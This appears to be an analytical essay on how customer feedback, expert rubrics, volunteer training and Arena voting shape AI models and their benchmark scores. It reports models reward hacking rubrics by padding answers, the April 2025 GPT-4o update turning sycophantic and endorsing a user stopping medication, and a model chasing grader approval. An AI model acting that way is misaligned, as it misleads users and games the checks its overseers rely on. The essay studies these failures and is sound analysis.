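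On launch day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had "more work ahead" on making the models nice to work with, and promised to prioritise this in upcoming releases. Ten days later, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Altman's statement in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and judged that most feedback on Astra had been negative. He complained that the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. The early testers had found a real weakness in time to warn OpenAI, which released the model anyway. Their criticism may still affect a later model, but by then many other users will have made the same complaint.

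Harvey's early access evaluators saw room for improvement in how Claude Opus 4.8 handled ambiguity, and Harvey published that criticism when it made the model available to its own customers. The weakness apparently remained in the version that shipped.

Customers may still have influence. A developer that hears the same complaint from thirty companies has no reason to credit any one of them, and a customer may not want the public to know that its product nearly failed. Still, developers and customers could agree to publish one or two cases. Anthropic could have done so in its article on Opus 4.6, where a specific example would have supported its main claim far better than the praise it printed.

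### When a customer's test becomes a target

A private benchmark can stop protecting against memorised answers once a customer uses it to test unreleased models. The customer has to send the questions through the developer's servers, and it may also send back the failures for the developer to study.

If the terms allow it, the developer could then train on the questions themselves. It could also write or commission tasks that closely resemble them. But a developer that never sees a question can still tune its model to the test if the customer tells it the score. Suppose it has five checkpoints of roughly equal quality and ships the one that does best on a legal benchmark. Some of that checkpoint's lead is probably luck, so the score will overstate how well the model handles legal work in general. The more often a developer chooses checkpoints this way, the less the test's scores reflect ability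 outside the test.

Developers have a commercial reason to care about such scores. Anthropic's marketing piece *Harvey transforms legal work with Claude* lists a high score on BigLaw Bench among its key results. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 included LAB-AA, a version of a newer benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers. The benchmark contains 120 assignments in 24 areas of law, according to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*. OpenAI advertised first place on it for its own legal product, Astra for Law, which combines GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and special instructions.

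There is no evidence that either developer trained on Harvey's questions, but there are plausible ways the benchmark could influence training. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw bench* describes an extension of American case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. Harvey built it with Snorkel AI, which it calls a leader in creating expert data "for frontier AI". Snorkel AI would therefore know which legal problems defeat current models, and could sell developers new data of the same type without revealing any benchmark questions. Whether it has done so is unknown.

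Benchmark designers can make near-perfect scores harder to reach. Harvey's newer benchmark, LAB, has what the company calls a tough "all-pass" score. Judging by the name, it probably counts an assignment only if the model meets every requirement. According to Harvey, Opus 4.8 was the first model to exceed 10% on it, months after its predecessors had scored about 90% on BigLaw Bench. The two tests contain different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a company could choose very different numbers from the same tester depending on whether it wanted to impress customers or find faults.

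A model that has learned to please graders could do well on every launch chart and still be frustrating to use. Mowshowitz, an experienced reviewer, suspects something like this of GPT-6.2 Astra. It seemed to him very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one reviewer's impression, and he does not blame customers' benchmarks.

### Why launch testimonials are weak evidence

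The public mostly hears from early customers through quotations on launch pages. Partners have incentives not to criticise in public, and their quotations rarely describe what they did or how often it worked.

In his comment for the launch of Opus 4.6, reprinted in Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic*, Arruda called it the best Anthropic model Shopify had tested and said it had gone "above and beyond", "creating details I didn't even know I wanted". Four days later, in an article by Anthropic, he used nearly the same words to describe how the model handled a request to move something into another menu. A large company's broad endorsement seems to have rested at least partly on one engineer's pleasant surprise at a small task.

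Customers can also praise a model more strongly in a launch quotation than they do elsewhere. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5, Vercel called it the best AI model for frontend work (building the visible part of a website) and put it "in a category of its own". On its own site the same day, Vercel wrote that the model's code quality "matches or exceeds the best models available", which allows that other models may be as good. Vercel had reason to want the launch to go well, because it was also announcing that customers could use GPT-5 through its services and releasing a coding platform built around the model.

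Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) contrasted the mixed reviews GPT-5 received in its first 24 hours with the praise, sometimes qualified, from people who had had early access. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, criticised OpenAI's performance graphs as misleading. It also reported that on ARC-AGI, a pair of visual-puzzle benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 65.7% on the older set and 9.9% on the harder one, below the 66.7% and 16% scored by Grok 4 Thinking, a rival model from xAI.

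Cursor and Vercel were talking about code, so those results do not contradict them. GPT-5 may well have been the best model for their purposes and mediocre at puzzles. But readers of a launch page full of coding companies could easily conclude that the model was ahead at everything.

If Sottiaux's defence of GPT-6.2 is right and the models changed substantially in the last few days before launch, early reviews, whether favourable or hostile, describe a version the public never received. Harvey's 90.2% score for Opus 4.6 may not apply to the released model either, because it came from a pre-production version. A customer could settle this by repeating its benchmark after launch and publishing both scores.

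Independent testers work with the released model and have less reason to leave out bad news. Latent Space reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that it invented facts less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored about 80 points higher on one test of long office tasks. But it scored about 80 points lower on GDPval-AA v2, another test of professional work, and slipped by two or three points on tests of banking tasks, scientific coding and reasoning over long documents. It also cost 75% more per task.

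## How outside feedback enters training

Before a customer's comment in a Slack channel can change a model, someone at the developer has to turn it into training data. The simplest form is an example answer, which the developer can use in supervised fine-tuning. But people find it much easier to judge an answer than to write a better one, so developers also collect judgements, which they have to convert into numbers before using them in training.

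### From comparisons to scores

A reviewer typically sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early project that used an eight-point scale but reduced each result to a win or a loss for training. The comparison records only that one answer was judged better than the other, and both may be poor or wrong.

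The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of contests, connects the scores of two answers to the chance that a reviewer prefers one of them:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The formula predicts that two answers with equal scores will each win half the time, and that A will win 75% of the time if its score is 1.1 higher than B's. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible. If reviewers chose A over B in three-quarters of the comparisons, the best fit is a gap of about 1.1. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

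This process does not record the reviewer's reasons. A lawyer who prefers an answer because it cites the right statute produces the same record as one who prefers it for its short paragraphs. Lambert warns that the finished model can pick up reviewers' biases, including preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with the user.

According to Lambert, comparisons also work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, because each model answers differently. This gives an advantage to people who can use unreleased checkpoints. But collecting comparisons takes time. Lambert gives the example of a fairly small contract with a data company, worth about $500,000, that lasts six weeks. The company delivers comparisons in weekly batches, and the developer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A customer who receives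 a model a few days before launch cannot take part in a cycle like that, although its judgements might still help train the next version.

### From scores to a changed model

The reward model's scores then guide reinforcement learning. Without a limit, this training would push the model towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including nonsense that exploits a flaw in it. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

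average reward - β × drift

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. To measure drift, the developer divides the new probability of each answer by its starting probability, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over the answers the new model gives. The measure is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. At the best point, the developer can gain nothing by moving a little probability from one answer to another, so r - β × log(new probability/starting probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging that condition gives

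new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β)/Z

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. When β is small, even a slight difference in score can change the model's behaviour a great deal, while a large β keeps the model close to where it started.

### A worked example

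Suppose a user asks a model to tidy up a customer database. In answer A, the model starts work at once, and in answer B, it first asks which records to keep. In this invented example, the developer's business partners prefer A 75% of the time, perhaps because their automated products have nobody on hand to answer questions. Other users prefer A only 40% of the time.

If partners supply 80% of the comparisons, A wins 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68% of them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap is log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. If β is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.75/0.5), or about 4.5, so the model picks A 82% of the time.

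If partners supply only 20% of the comparisons, A wins 47% of them and the trained model picks it 44% of the time.

| Partners' share of comparisons | A wins | Score gap, A minus B | Trained model picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | -0.41 | 31% |
| 20% | 47% | -0.12 | 44% |
| 80% | 68% | 0.75 | 82% |
| 100% | 75% | 1.10 | 90% |

Each person holds the same opinion in every row of this table. The developer changes only whose comparisons it collects, and that is enough to reverse the model's usual behaviour. This reversal happens once partners supply about 29% of the comparisons, so they can determine the result while being a minority of the reviewers and a tiny fraction of the users.

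Training can also exaggerate a majority. Reviewers preferred A in 68% of the comparisons, but the model picks it 82% of the time. The size of this effect depends on β. At β = 1, the model would pick A 68% of the time, as the reviewers did, and at β = 0.25 it would do so 95% of the time.

The example reduces training to one request, two possible answers and a single reward, whereas a developer combines several rewards over a vast range of requests. It assumes that the reward model reproduces the win rates perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that the model has no information about who is asking, but it often does, because a business's product sends its own instructions along with the user's request. A model could learn to act at once inside a coding tool and to ask questions elsewhere, in which case the companies that helped to train GPT-5 on coding may have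 had little effect on how it responds to anyone else.

Labs do not publish the figures needed to repeat this calculation for a real model, in particular the share of comparisons each group supplies. According to Lambert, even the balance between judgements by humans and by other AI models is unknown for the latest systems.

### Scoring answers with a rubric

Experts can also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. Unlike a comparison, a rubric records some of the reasons behind the experts' judgements. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in May 2025. Physicians wrote its criteria for judging a model's answers in realistic conversations about health.

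*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scoring rule. Each criterion adds points for something desirable or subtracts points for something undesirable. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria that apply to it, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for urging emergency care and 5 for asking when the pain began, and deducts 5 for an overconfident diagnosis. An answer that urges emergency care but makes the overconfident diagnosis scores (10 - 5)/15, or 0.33.

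A developer can use that score directly as the reward, without training a reward model on comparisons. Researchers have done this with HealthBench. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a language model judged whether each answer met each criterion. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations to train small Qwen3 models and kept the other 1,000 for testing. These experiments show that physicians' criteria can be used to train a model, but not that OpenAI uses HealthBench this way.

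A model trained with rubrics may learn to collect points without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that about 76% of HealthBench's criteria reward the presence of something in the answer, and about 23% reward the absence of something. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material, even when a worried patient needs two clear sentences. About 90% of the paper's own rubrics rewarded presence, and the patterns it found with them also appeared with HealthBench, but more weakly.

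### Iceland's volunteers and GPT-4

An early case of outsiders training a frontier model before its launch comes from Iceland. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023) reported that 40 volunteers, organised by the Icelandic language technology company Miðeind, had spent the previous few weeks training the model to respond better in Icelandic. Icelandic was the first language other than English to feature in the model's development phase, and the work was one of six special projects connected with the release. The access came through a political visit to the United States in spring 2022, when Iceland's president and several ministers met OpenAI's Sam Altman.

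OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* explains that each volunteer gave GPT-4 a prompt, received four answers, chose the best one and edited it into an ideal answer. Choosing one answer over three others provides three comparisons for a reward model, and the edited version is an example that GPT-4 can imitate.

OpenAI claims that this method gets results with just 100 examples. Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples and been disappointed. The difference can't be credited to the method alone, because GPT-4 was a far more capable model to begin with. Miðeind's chief executive, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, said that the ability to write grammatical Icelandic "just wasn't there with GPT-3".

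The evidence of an effect is also thin. OpenAI shows that GPT-4 gave the correct Icelandic name for Donald Duck, Andrés Önd, which GPT-3 and ChatGPT had both got wrong. But it gives no test scores from before and after the volunteers' work, so GPT-4 may have been able to do so before they began. After one round of training, GPT-4 correctly answered that Icelandic babies commonly nap outdoors in prams, but its Icelandic still contained grammar and spelling mistakes.

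Neither OpenAI nor the Icelandic government says whether the version launched in March had already been through that round. The volunteers helped train GPT-4 before its release, but their work may have reached the public only in a later version.

### The physicians behind HealthBench

OpenAI's work with physicians is larger and has lasted much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries and contains 5,000 conversations. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health research, puts the number of criteria at about 49,000, which is roughly ten per conversation. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for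 the company by June 2026.

Singhal describes three layers of physicians. Some informally advise OpenAI on strategy. A larger group talks constantly with its staff on Slack, compares models' answers, looks for dangerous ones and tests new products. A few close advisers gather the others' views and turn them into "evals and model training data". Physicians tested ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, in nine waves over six months, whereas Anthropic's customers had only days with Claude Opus 4.6. But a physician's opinion has to pass through the close advisers and OpenAI's researchers before it can affect the model, and any of them may decide that it does not matter.

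OpenAI has been less clear about whether the rubrics train its models or only test them. In its June 2026 article, it describes them as a way for researchers to measure answers. But on the OpenAI Podcast's *Building AI for better healthcare* (2026), Nate Gross, the company's head of health, said that scoring answers against the criteria helped OpenAI find where a model needed to improve, collect more data and "do additional post training". If so, the physicians at least influence which subjects OpenAI trains the model on, though it is unclear whether the rubric score itself serves as a reward.

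HealthBench scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, against 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of the examples that existing models had handled worst, GPT-4o scored zero. Singhal said in early 2026 that OpenAI's models had reached about 40% and competitors' current models were in the 20% range.

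These gains cannot all be due to the physicians. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasons at length before it answers, which would probably have improved its medical advice without any doctor's help. The lead over competitors is also hard to interpret. OpenAI used the same network of physicians to improve its models and to write the test, so its models may fit that network's preferences unusually well. Singhal responds that they also do well on other people's benchmarks. Training two copies of one model, one with the physicians' data and one without, would better measure their influence, but none of these scores comes from such a comparison.

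### When the experts disagree

A rubric's reliability depends on how far experts agree about it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. In each case, at least two of them had independently decided whether an answer met a particular criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Most of the variation in the physicians' judgements (81.8%) depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and differences between physicians explained only 2.4%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict doctors were not the cause. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem just by choosing its experts more carefully.

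The physicians disagreed most often, in 30% of cases, about whether an answer had sought context properly. This is close to the choice in the worked example, where the model acts at once in one answer and asks first in the other. Even people trained in the same profession may have no settled view for the model to learn.

Fuller test conversations might prevent some disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked information or used ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. But missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

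HealthBench normally uses an AI model, GPT-4.1, to apply the physicians' criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that in OpenAI's own check, two physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and the model agreed with a physician at rates in the same range. The model is therefore about as good a substitute for a physician as another physician would be. But if a developer trains on GPT-4.1's verdicts, a product used by millions of people can learn to consistently take one side of a question that divides doctors.

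### Clinicians and mental-health answers

The most complete account of experts influencing a released model concerns conversations with people in distress. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped with the work over several months. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, some rated the safety of answers from different models, and others analysed the answers or advised on OpenAI's general approach.

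OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to desirable and undesirable behaviour and had outside experts review its definitions and policies. It then gave the model further post-training. The ideal answers could have been used for supervised fine-tuning and the ratings as rewards, but OpenAI does not say how it used either.

Psychiatrists and psychologists then graded more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests comparing the new model with the August version of GPT-5.

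| Type of conversation | Answers graded by clinicians | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' grades are more independent evidence than the automated tests, but they compare the update with an older model, so part of the improvement may have come with the original GPT-5. The automated tests, which do use the original GPT-5 as the baseline, measure how well the model follows guides that OpenAI wrote. OpenAI also estimated that answers falling short of those guides had become 65% to 80% less common in ordinary use. None of these figures measures whether users fared better.

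The clinicians agreed on whether an answer from the model was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Two clinicians would have disagreed on roughly one answer in four.

OpenAI identified the kind of expert involved, described their contribution, named the update and published results from before and after it. The accounts of early customers lack much of this detail. However, OpenAI did not name the individual clinicians or link any of them to a specific change, and its article does not show how much they improved the update.

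### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outside feedback made GPT-4o worse in its April 2025 update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the truth. A new signal can weaken the primary signal's influence even if the developer leaves the primary signal unchanged. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while a signal from users' clicks scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the clicks have a weight of 0.2,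 the honest answer still leads by 0.6 points. With β = 0.5, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer then picks the honest one 77% of the time. If the developer raises the weight to 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points and the model picks the honest one only 40% of the time. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

Clicks are a poor guide to this kind of fault because users decide whether to click soon after reading an answer, long before they find out whether the advice was good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports that the updated model praised an absurd business idea and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication.

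OpenAI trusted users' positive reaction in the A/B test over the unease its expert testers felt about the update. Those testers were its own staff, not outside assessors or customers, and were experienced designers of model behaviour who knew its Model Spec well. Their warning was vague, as some were more worried about a change in tone and style and none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and its other tests generally looked good.

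OpenAI later said that launching the update was "the wrong call". The company rolled it back within days, and restoring the previous version took about 24 hours.

The thumbs-up signal may not have been the only cause. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it thought several changes had contributed. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. That would help explain why OpenAI could reduce much of the harm by rewriting the system prompt before it replaced the model.

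OpenAI promised afterwards to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned, "in some cases", to add an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could try a model and comment on it directly before launch. These volunteers could explain that a model was flattering them, which a thumbs-up rating doesn't show. But they would be self-selected, and probably keener on AI than the average user.

It is unclear whether the alpha phase went ahead. In July 2025, Georgetown Law reviewed OpenAI's promised corrections, including more ways for users to test models before release, and concluded that outsiders could not know whether the company had carried them out. OpenAI had not arranged independent verification. That December, its executives named "Alpha customers" for GPT-5.2, but these were businesses, not ordinary ChatGPT users who had volunteered.

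## Choosing between versions by public vote

OpenAI ran the A/B test of its GPT-4o update inside ChatGPT, on users it picked. AI developers can also test unreleased models on public comparison sites, where anyone can vote. The best known is Arena. It began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, then became a company called LMArena before taking its current name.

### How votes become ratings

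Visitors to Arena compare two unnamed models' answers to the same request and pick the better one or declare a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the official rankings, so a famous name should not help a model.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a rating for each model. Developers also use this formula to train reward models, which score single answers. Arena's ratings use the same scale as chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 15-point lead should win about 52% of its contests, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

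A visitor would barely notice a 15-point difference between two models, but it can move a model many places on the leaderboard. In the ranking for November 23 to 29, 2026, reported in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was seventh with 1,503 points, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 22nd with 1,488.

### Private tests and the luck of the best score

When a developer submits an unreleased version, LMArena collects votes on it under a code name and sends the developer the result privately. The developer can enter several versions at once and release whichever it likes. Only a released model gets a public rating. LMArena describes these tests as a way for companies to "experiment and learn about what to release publicly". According to LMArena, the site had hosted more than 300 of these tests by late May 2025, compared with just over 400 public models.

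Visitors who vote in these tests have an unusually open form of early access. They do not apply or sign anything, and they do not know whose model they are testing.

As with customers' private benchmarks, a developer that picks the best of several scores is partly picking luck, and simple statistics show how much. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of ratings fall within 10 points of the truth. Any one version then has a 6.7% chance of scoring more than 15 points too high. The chance that none of the ten does so is 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 50%. Half the time, therefore, the best version's rating is at least 15 points too high. The average excess is also about 15 points. In general,

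expected excess = m × standard error

where m is the average of the highest value among that many random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten versions, m is 1.54.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess, standard error 10 | Expected excess, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
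| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

A standard error of 10 is realistic for a short test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, first in the November ranking, had a margin of ±10 after 4,255 votes. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so after 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum, the margin would be about ±20. If these are the usual 95% margins, ±20 corresponds to a standard error of about 10.

The excess fades as people vote on the released model, because the luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones. If Arena pools 1,000 private votes with 2,000 new ones, an excess of 15 points falls to 5. But developers advertise their ratings at launch, when the excess is largest.

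In practice the versions also differ in how much voters like them. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the standard error, the best of ten will score about 22 points above the group's average. Half of that lead is luck that new votes will remove, and the other half reflects voters' real preference for that version.

### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

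*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the main investigation of private testing. It draws on 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its competitors.

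Singh and colleagues looked for private versions by collecting contests from January to March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 10 versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested all of its versions in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Another 16 on the site's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private versions from academic labs. They acknowledge that a model can be wrong about its maker. Meta's count is high partly because its launch fell within the period they studied.

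The public rankings also show signs of the practice. A Gemini model from Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and a newer Gemini model took the lead a day later. Google is unlikely to have made that model in a day, so it had probably been testing several versions already.

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of having an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. In a point-by-point reply, Arena said that its policy had been public since March 1, 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, though some of Cohere's entries were experiments for Singh and colleagues' paper. Even if the policy is open to every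 developer, it can still mostly benefit companies that know about it and have many versions to enter.

The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their figures conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the spread between versions, and that the result depended on it. Arena estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is the more plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone. It matches the last row of the table for a standard error of 5, whereas a gain of 100 points from ten versions would require a standard error of about 65.

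Cohere also entered two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the copies did not differ meaningfully. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one moves ahead of four other models by chance. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

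Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the start-up Reka peaked at 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Developers also get more data by entering more versions. Cohere's share of visitors' requests rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

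Arena disputed a related figure, that open-source models accounted for only about 9% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the paper's 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Both figures are consistent with the finding that two companies received about 40% of the data.

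To test how useful the data is, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site's visitors.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
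|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge declined slightly, which suggests that the models had learned to suit the site's visitors without becoming more capable overall. Visitors also repeated 7.3% of the requests Cohere received from the site in December 2024 word for word in January, so one month's data includes some of the requests that models will be tested on the next month.

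Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment cannot show a 112% relative rise in win rate on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a correlation found among ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model with Arena-style requests, but only weak evidence of how many places the model would gain in Arena's rankings.

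Arena's broadest defence was that private testing helps developers find the version people like best. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" on X if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences. This is a reasonable defence of whatever part of a model's lead isn't due to luck, provided that voters like an answer because it is good and the developer releases the version they chose.

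### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta met neither condition convincingly when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena. That score put it in second place. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

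Meta disclosed the difference with the word "experimental", but few readers would have guessed from it how large the gap was. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and they promised to tighten their policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports Meta's explanation that it had been experimenting. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, separately denied that the company had trained its models on test questions.

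Picking the luckiest of several equally good versions could not plausibly explain a fall of 30 places, and the two versions of Maverick behaved differently. Visitors had early access to a model that people who downloaded Maverick never received, so their votes gave Meta a number for its announcement but had no visible effect on the product.

Ranking 32nd does not prove that the released model was poor. The Decoder noted that older systems such as Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time, and that score differences were often slight.

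### What voters reward

The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's contests. Its answers were consistently longer than its opponents', with more formatting and frequent emoticons. This does not establish which of those features won votes, but Meta had tuned the model to please people and presumably kept what worked. People also vote as hastily as ChatGPT users click thumbs-up, which favours answers that look confident, friendly and thorough.

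Arena tries to correct for this with "style control", which adds measures of style, such as an answer's length and formatting, to the Bradley-Terry formula. Arena can then estimate how much voters favour long or heavily formatted answers in general, and separate that effect from each model's rating. In principle, the adjusted rating predicts how a model would do against an opponent that wrote in the same style.

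Style control can correct only for what Arena measures, and warmth and flattery are harder to measure than length and headings. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd. It may have had real advantages, but given how Meta had tuned it, much of its appeal more likely lay in qualities the correction missed. Style control can also overcorrect, because some questions need a long answer.

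In 2026 Arena added a separate measure of factuality, which extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. The measure shows readers when a popular model is often wrong, but it doesn't change what people vote for.

The voters are also unrepresentative of AI users. Singh and colleagues say they are disproportionately software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site's visitors had become more international. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

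### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of late October 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased versions at once and withdraw any of them. Developers cannot withdraw a model that is already public, because Arena will finish the test and publish the score.

If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the model's rating as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. In 2025 Arena promised this only for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel, and set the threshold at 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

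Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger measures: publishing every score, including those of private versions, and capping each developer at perhaps three versions at a time. Arena's policy includes neither, so readers of the leaderboard still cannot tell whether a model was its developer's only entry or the best of 27.

Arena has done more to prevent another case like Maverick. A developer can now launch a model on the site up to two weeks before releasing it elsewhere, but only if it confirms in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Arena does not require this confirmation after an ordinary anonymous test, and relies mainly on the new votes for protection.

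The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed the developer of a public model to choose its system prompt for the test. A well-chosen prompt could have made the model more charming on Arena than it was for customers. In a smaller change, the October version omits this permission.

### What labs buy

Arena removes personal information from conversations in private tests, then shares them with the developers to "help them improve their models". It also sells labs detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback, with representative samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times. The investment research firm Sacra reports that this business reached more than $30 million in annualised revenue within four months of its launch.

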